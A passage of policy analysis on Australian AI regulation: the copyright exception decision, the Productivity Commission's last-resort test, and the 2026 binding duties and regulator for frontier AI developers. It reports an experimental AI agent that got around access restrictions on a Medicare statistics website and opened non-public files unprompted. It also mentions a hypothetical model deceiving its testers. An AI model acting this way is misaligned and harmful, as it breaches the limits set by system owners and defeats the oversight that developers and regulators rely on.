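Copyright is a useful test because the government's decision differed from the Commission's ideas. Developers copy huge numbers of books, songs, images and web pages to train a model, and Australian law requires them to get permission from the copyright holders first. In its interim report, the Commission asked whether the law should change. It raised the possibility of an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections of works, but did not make this a draft recommendation.

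Ministers quickly distanced themselves from the idea. Asked about it on 6 August, Chalmers said that "we haven't been working up ways to change the copyright regime" and pointed to Ayres's comment that existing copyright law already applied to AI. After the roundtable, he left the matter to a process run by the Attorney-General, Michelle Rowland. The government ruled out a copyright exception in October, according to the law firm Piper Alderman's *Australia now has a national AI plan*.

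Scott Farquhar, the Tech Council's chair and a former head of the software company Atlassian, noted in a 2025 speech that the Commission had recommended copyright changes in 2016 and that Australia remained "an outlier". He argued that the law deterred AI companies from training or hosting models in the country. The government rejected the copyright exception in 2025 despite the Commission's interest, strong industry lobbying and the promise of more data centres. This suggests that none of these was enough to settle AI policy.

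Both decisions can be explained more simply by the government's preference for leaving the main laws as they were. That meant no AI act, which unions and safety groups wanted, and no copyright exception, which technology companies wanted. The Commission's advice on guardrails was the easiest course for a cautious government, but the copyright exception it floated was harder because it would have set ministers against artists and media companies.

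The Commission then moved towards the government's position. In September it held a roundtable on copyright and AI, and in December it called changes to the law "premature" and recommended three years of monitoring, possibly followed by an independent review. Its own reasons were that markets for licensing works to AI developers were growing and that foreign courts had not yet settled how far their countries' copyright exceptions reached. It still thought that Australian copyright law made the country less attractive for training AI, and it left open changing the law later.

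## Do the mandatory rules announced in 2026 overturn the Commission's advice?

The rules overturn part of the Commission's advice. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced binding duties for the companies that build the most advanced AI models, and a regulator to enforce them. This is AI-specific regulation, which the Commission wanted only as a last resort. For most other uses of AI, the government is still working through general laws, as the Commission advised. The case for independent testing of models is fairly strong by the Commission's own standard, but a technology-neutral law could probably have dealt with most late reporting.

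### The change of direction in July

The government returned to binding rules before it knew of any incident. In a speech at the University of Sydney in July 2026, Albanese promised that the government would legislate national AI standards early in 2027. He also created an Office of AI in his own department. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, its job is to coordinate the design of the standards, which will set energy and water requirements for large AI data centres and protect Australian creators' copyright. Matulionyte (2026), in *Australia wants to 'manage' AI. What will that look like?*, reported that data centre operators would have to underwrite their own power supply and avoid pushing up household bills.

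The law firm White & Case concluded in *Australian AI Update* that the government had reversed its earlier policy and now believed AI "requires purpose-built regulation". That is right about the form of the rules, but the firmest commitments in July were about data centres and copyright rather than the dangers of the models.

The data centre rules are hard to reconcile with the last-resort test. A data centre that streams films draws on the same grid and water supply as one that trains AI, so electricity, water and planning laws could impose the same requirements on both. The Commission had also recommended three years of monitoring before any change on copyright. Albanese promised new laws, though Matulionyte noted that he did not make clear what they would contain.

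### The Medicare incident and the rapid review

On 18 June an AI agent built by OpenAI got around access restrictions on a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) reported that the agent, an experimental model OpenAI was using for internal training and evaluation, was researching government spending on medicines. OpenAI said it had not authorised these actions. Albanese said the government did not believe the agent had reached any personal information. White's *Global AI cybersecurity concerns face new twist following Australia Medicare portal breach* described the incident as the first publicly disclosed case of an AI agent entering a government website without human instruction.

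*Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reported that OpenAI knew about the breach in August but did not tell the government until September. OpenAI emailed a general inbox that staff check once a day, according to *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (The Straits Times, 2026). *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that mandatory breach reporting became a possible part of the 2027 laws within days of the public disclosure.

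Albanese's department also ran a rapid review with the Office of AI, the AI Safety Institute, cyber security agencies and Services Australia, which administers the website. The review was meant to assess how well existing AI governance and laws work against such incidents, according to The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026). On 10 November the government published and accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations but kept the findings confidential.

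The recommendations are cautious. One is that the government "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting of incidents and of misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct by an AI system that its developer did not intend. Another is that officials consider changes to criminal law. Others cover the government's own defences, such as making fewer of its systems reachable from the internet. Albanese went further on the day he released them, saying that reporting would be compulsory.

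### The six duties

The duties will apply to all frontier AI companies operating in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government defines these companies as developers of the most technologically advanced models. Jacqueline So's *Federal government announces new AI safety regulator, new requirements* (2026) listed all six duties. Some closely resemble the guardrails the government proposed in 2024.

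| New duty | Closest guardrail from 2024 |
|---|---|
| Maintain security controls at every stage of development and deployment | Secure the system and check its data |
| Identify and manage serious risks from models | Run a risk management process |
| Notify the government rapidly of incidents | No close equivalent |
| Allow independent evaluation of models | Assess and certify compliance, or have someone else do it |
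| Maintain and publish safety and security frameworks | Set up and publish a process for accountability |
| Respond to new standards and rules as the technology changes | No close equivalent |

The government mainly revived the part of the 2024 proposal that dealt with developers. It left out the guardrails that would have ensured that humans could oversee AI, and that people were told when AI makes decisions about them and could challenge the outcome. Those guardrails mattered most to people affected by AI systems, such as job applicants.

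The regulator will be able to impose "significant penalties" on companies that breach the duties, including those that refuse independent checks or fail to report incidents quickly. The Institute will carry out the checks, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It will also work with the regulator on technical oversight, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The Institute therefore remains a technical body, but companies will have more reason to cooperate with it. It has so far worked with developers through voluntary agreements, whereas under the new law a company that refused its checks could face a penalty.

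It is doubtful whether the Institute can do this work on its small budget. The rapid review asked the Institute to consider what research and evaluation capacity it needs. Prins Ralson, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the skilled people were in the government's plan.

### What the bill has to settle

In November the government had still not set a date for introducing the bill, or published a threshold for "frontier", a scale of penalties or a deadline for reporting incidents. It is also unclear what happens when a model does badly in an evaluation. Companies will face penalties for refusing an evaluation, but the government did not specify in its announcement whether the regulator could keep a dangerous model off the market.

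It is also unclear how far the law will reach. The agent in the June incident was an experimental model inside a foreign company, so a law limited to products on sale in Australia would not have covered it. The new duties apply to development as well as deployment, so they might cover such a model if Parliament extends them to work done overseas. According to Bot Mutiny, Albanese did not answer directly when reporters asked whether the incident would have breached the proposed laws.

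### The parliamentary committee

Parliament had set up its own inquiry in August, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, with Labor and Liberal co-chairs. In an early letter to Albanese in October, the committee recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that the committee also wanted security agencies to get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. Both ideas are more intrusive than the duties Albanese later announced.

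The committee's final report, in November, made more than 40 recommendations. According to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*, the committee supported the AI safety regulator and wanted a permanent parliamentary committee to watch AI. It also recommended a way to make AI companies pay for the Australian works they train on, with penalties for those that don't. It was milder on workplaces, asking the government to encourage employers to consult staff before introducing AI.

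The committee's support for the regulator is weak evidence that Parliament reached the same view independently. Albanese had announced the regulator two weeks earlier, and an adviser in his office had marked up a draft of the October letter, according to The Queenslander's *'Political' concerns after AI inquiry's letter vetted* (2026). David Pocock, an independent senator, worried that the committee was serving a political purpose, but its co-chairs insisted that it was working independently.

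### Do the duties pass the last-resort test?

Ministers have not publicly justified the duties by the Commission's test, so applying it requires inference. The test starts with whether AI makes serious harm more likely. The June breach did little damage, and Albanese called its direct implications minor, but the agent broke in without being asked to. A more capable agent could do far more harm on a more sensitive system, and its developer is in the best position to prevent that. One cyber incident is weaker support for a duty to manage every serious risk from a model, which could include help with making weapons, so the government would need other evidence to justify that broader duty.

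The next steps are to check whether current law covers the risk and, if not, whether an amendment would. The Commission expected the agency that already regulates a field to do this work, but no Australian agency specifically regulates the training of AI models. The rapid review came closest to doing this check, but the government has not released its findings, so outsiders cannot tell how thoroughly the review examined existing law.

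#### Computer crime

Australia's Criminal Code makes it an offence to gain unauthorised access to restricted data, but only if the offender intends the access and knows it is unauthorised. A hacker who steals a password clearly meets that test, but a company whose AI agent breaks in unprompted probably does not, unless prosecutors can show that its managers or culture tolerated such conduct. Albanese did not directly answer when a reporter asked whether OpenAI had escaped charges because it had not technically broken the law. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

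Parliament could close this gap without an AI-specific law. Since 2024 the Criminal Code has made a company liable for failing to prevent people acting for it from bribing foreign officials, unless it had adequate procedures to stop them. The rapid review suggested exploring a similar offence for a company whose AI model does harm when the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Parliament could make such an offence technology-neutral by covering any automated system, including a badly written program that floods a hospital's website with requests.

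#### Incident reporting

Existing duties to report mostly fall on the organisation that suffers a breach. The Privacy Act requires whoever holds personal information to report a serious breach of it, and critical infrastructure law puts a similar duty on the operator of the affected asset. Neither law was designed to make OpenAI tell Services Australia about its agent. An amendment could require any organisation to notify a system's owner within a few days of discovering that its software has entered the system without permission. This would have shortened the delay between August, when OpenAI knew about the breach, and its email in September, but not the weeks before OpenAI noticed. The amendment would apply to all software, not only AI.

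The amendment would not cover incidents that have no outside victim. For example, a developer might find in its own laboratory that a model deceives its testers, and no one else would know. The rapid review proposed that the government consider reporting of misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents, and explore legal protections for companies and others who disclose near misses. An AI-specific duty is easier to defend for incidents like these.

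#### Independent evaluation

This duty has the best claim to be a last resort, because a law that lets outsiders test a model before it causes harm has to specify which models it covers, which is difficult without mentioning AI. Ordinary product safety law would not have covered the June agent, because OpenAI was not selling it. The Commission accepted a similar argument for checking new cars before import, but car standards specify what a vehicle must achieve, and the government has not yet done this for AI models.

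#### The Commission's earlier objections

Two of the Commission's objections to the guardrails also apply to the new rules. First, it opposed treating general-purpose models as high-risk because they pass a technical threshold. The new rules single out such models too, and their threshold has not been published. They will almost certainly cover the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, two of the products the Commission worried about. Second, the Commission objected to regulating processes instead of outcomes, and most of the six duties are about processes.

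The Commission's complaint about duplicating existing law is weaker here, because little Australian law deals with how companies develop models. The cost to the economy should also be smaller than under the guardrails, because few companies build frontier models and the duties do not bind businesses that only use them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the parliamentary inquiry that the company would support mandatory incident reporting. That suggests the cost is bearable, although OpenAI was apologising for a breach and would have found it hard to oppose the requirement.

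### What the government left to existing law

For other uses of AI, the government is mostly following the route the Commission recommended. On 20 July, after Albanese's speech, it published a list of AI safety priorities for consumers, which Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) summarised. According to the Attorney-General's Department, the priorities include a digital duty of care, stronger privacy law, talks with unions and employers about safety at work, and possible changes to consumer law to deal with practices such as surveillance pricing. These mostly build on established areas of law.

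The digital duty of care has advanced furthest. The Senate Environment and Communications Legislation Committee's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026) examined a bill to amend online safety law, with provisions on risk assessments, protections for children and complaints. The government presents the duty as a way to make AI companies build in safety, but the bill places it within the general law on online harm, which is close to what the Commission meant by adapting existing frameworks.

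The new rules for frontier companies are also compatible with the Plan, even where they depart from the Commission's advice, because the Plan's safety chapter, *Keep Australians safe*, left room for targeted laws.

The government has done less of the groundwork. There is little public sign that it completed the full set of gap analyses in 2026. The July priorities still included consulting on privacy and examining options in consumer law, so work in those fields was unfinished. In *Safe and Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Health Care* (2025), one of the three reviews that the Commission had counted as complete, the health department found that the laws it examined probably needed only minor and technical changes. But it suggested that "economy-wide safeguards such as the proposed mandatory AI guardrails" might help where gaps did exist. The Plan that the government published five months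 later did not include those guardrails.

### What the Commission has said

Press reports of the November announcement include reactions from OpenAI and the technology profession but none from Wood or the Commission. Accounts of the parliamentary committee's work also mention no evidence from the Commission.

The closest thing to a comment from Wood is an essay published a week before Albanese made the Medicare breach public. In the essay, which appeared as Climate Control News' *Red tape warning* (2026), she argued that when something goes wrong, governments face intense pressure to respond quickly with "a new reporting requirement, screening check, procedure or safeguard". She was writing about regulation in general, mainly using the example of prefabricated housing. Her warning fits the duty to report incidents quite well, because the government adopted that duty within two months of an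 embarrassing disclosure. It fits the wider standards less well, since Albanese had promised them in July. The bill is also not expected until 2027, so officials still have time to check which duties existing law could impose.
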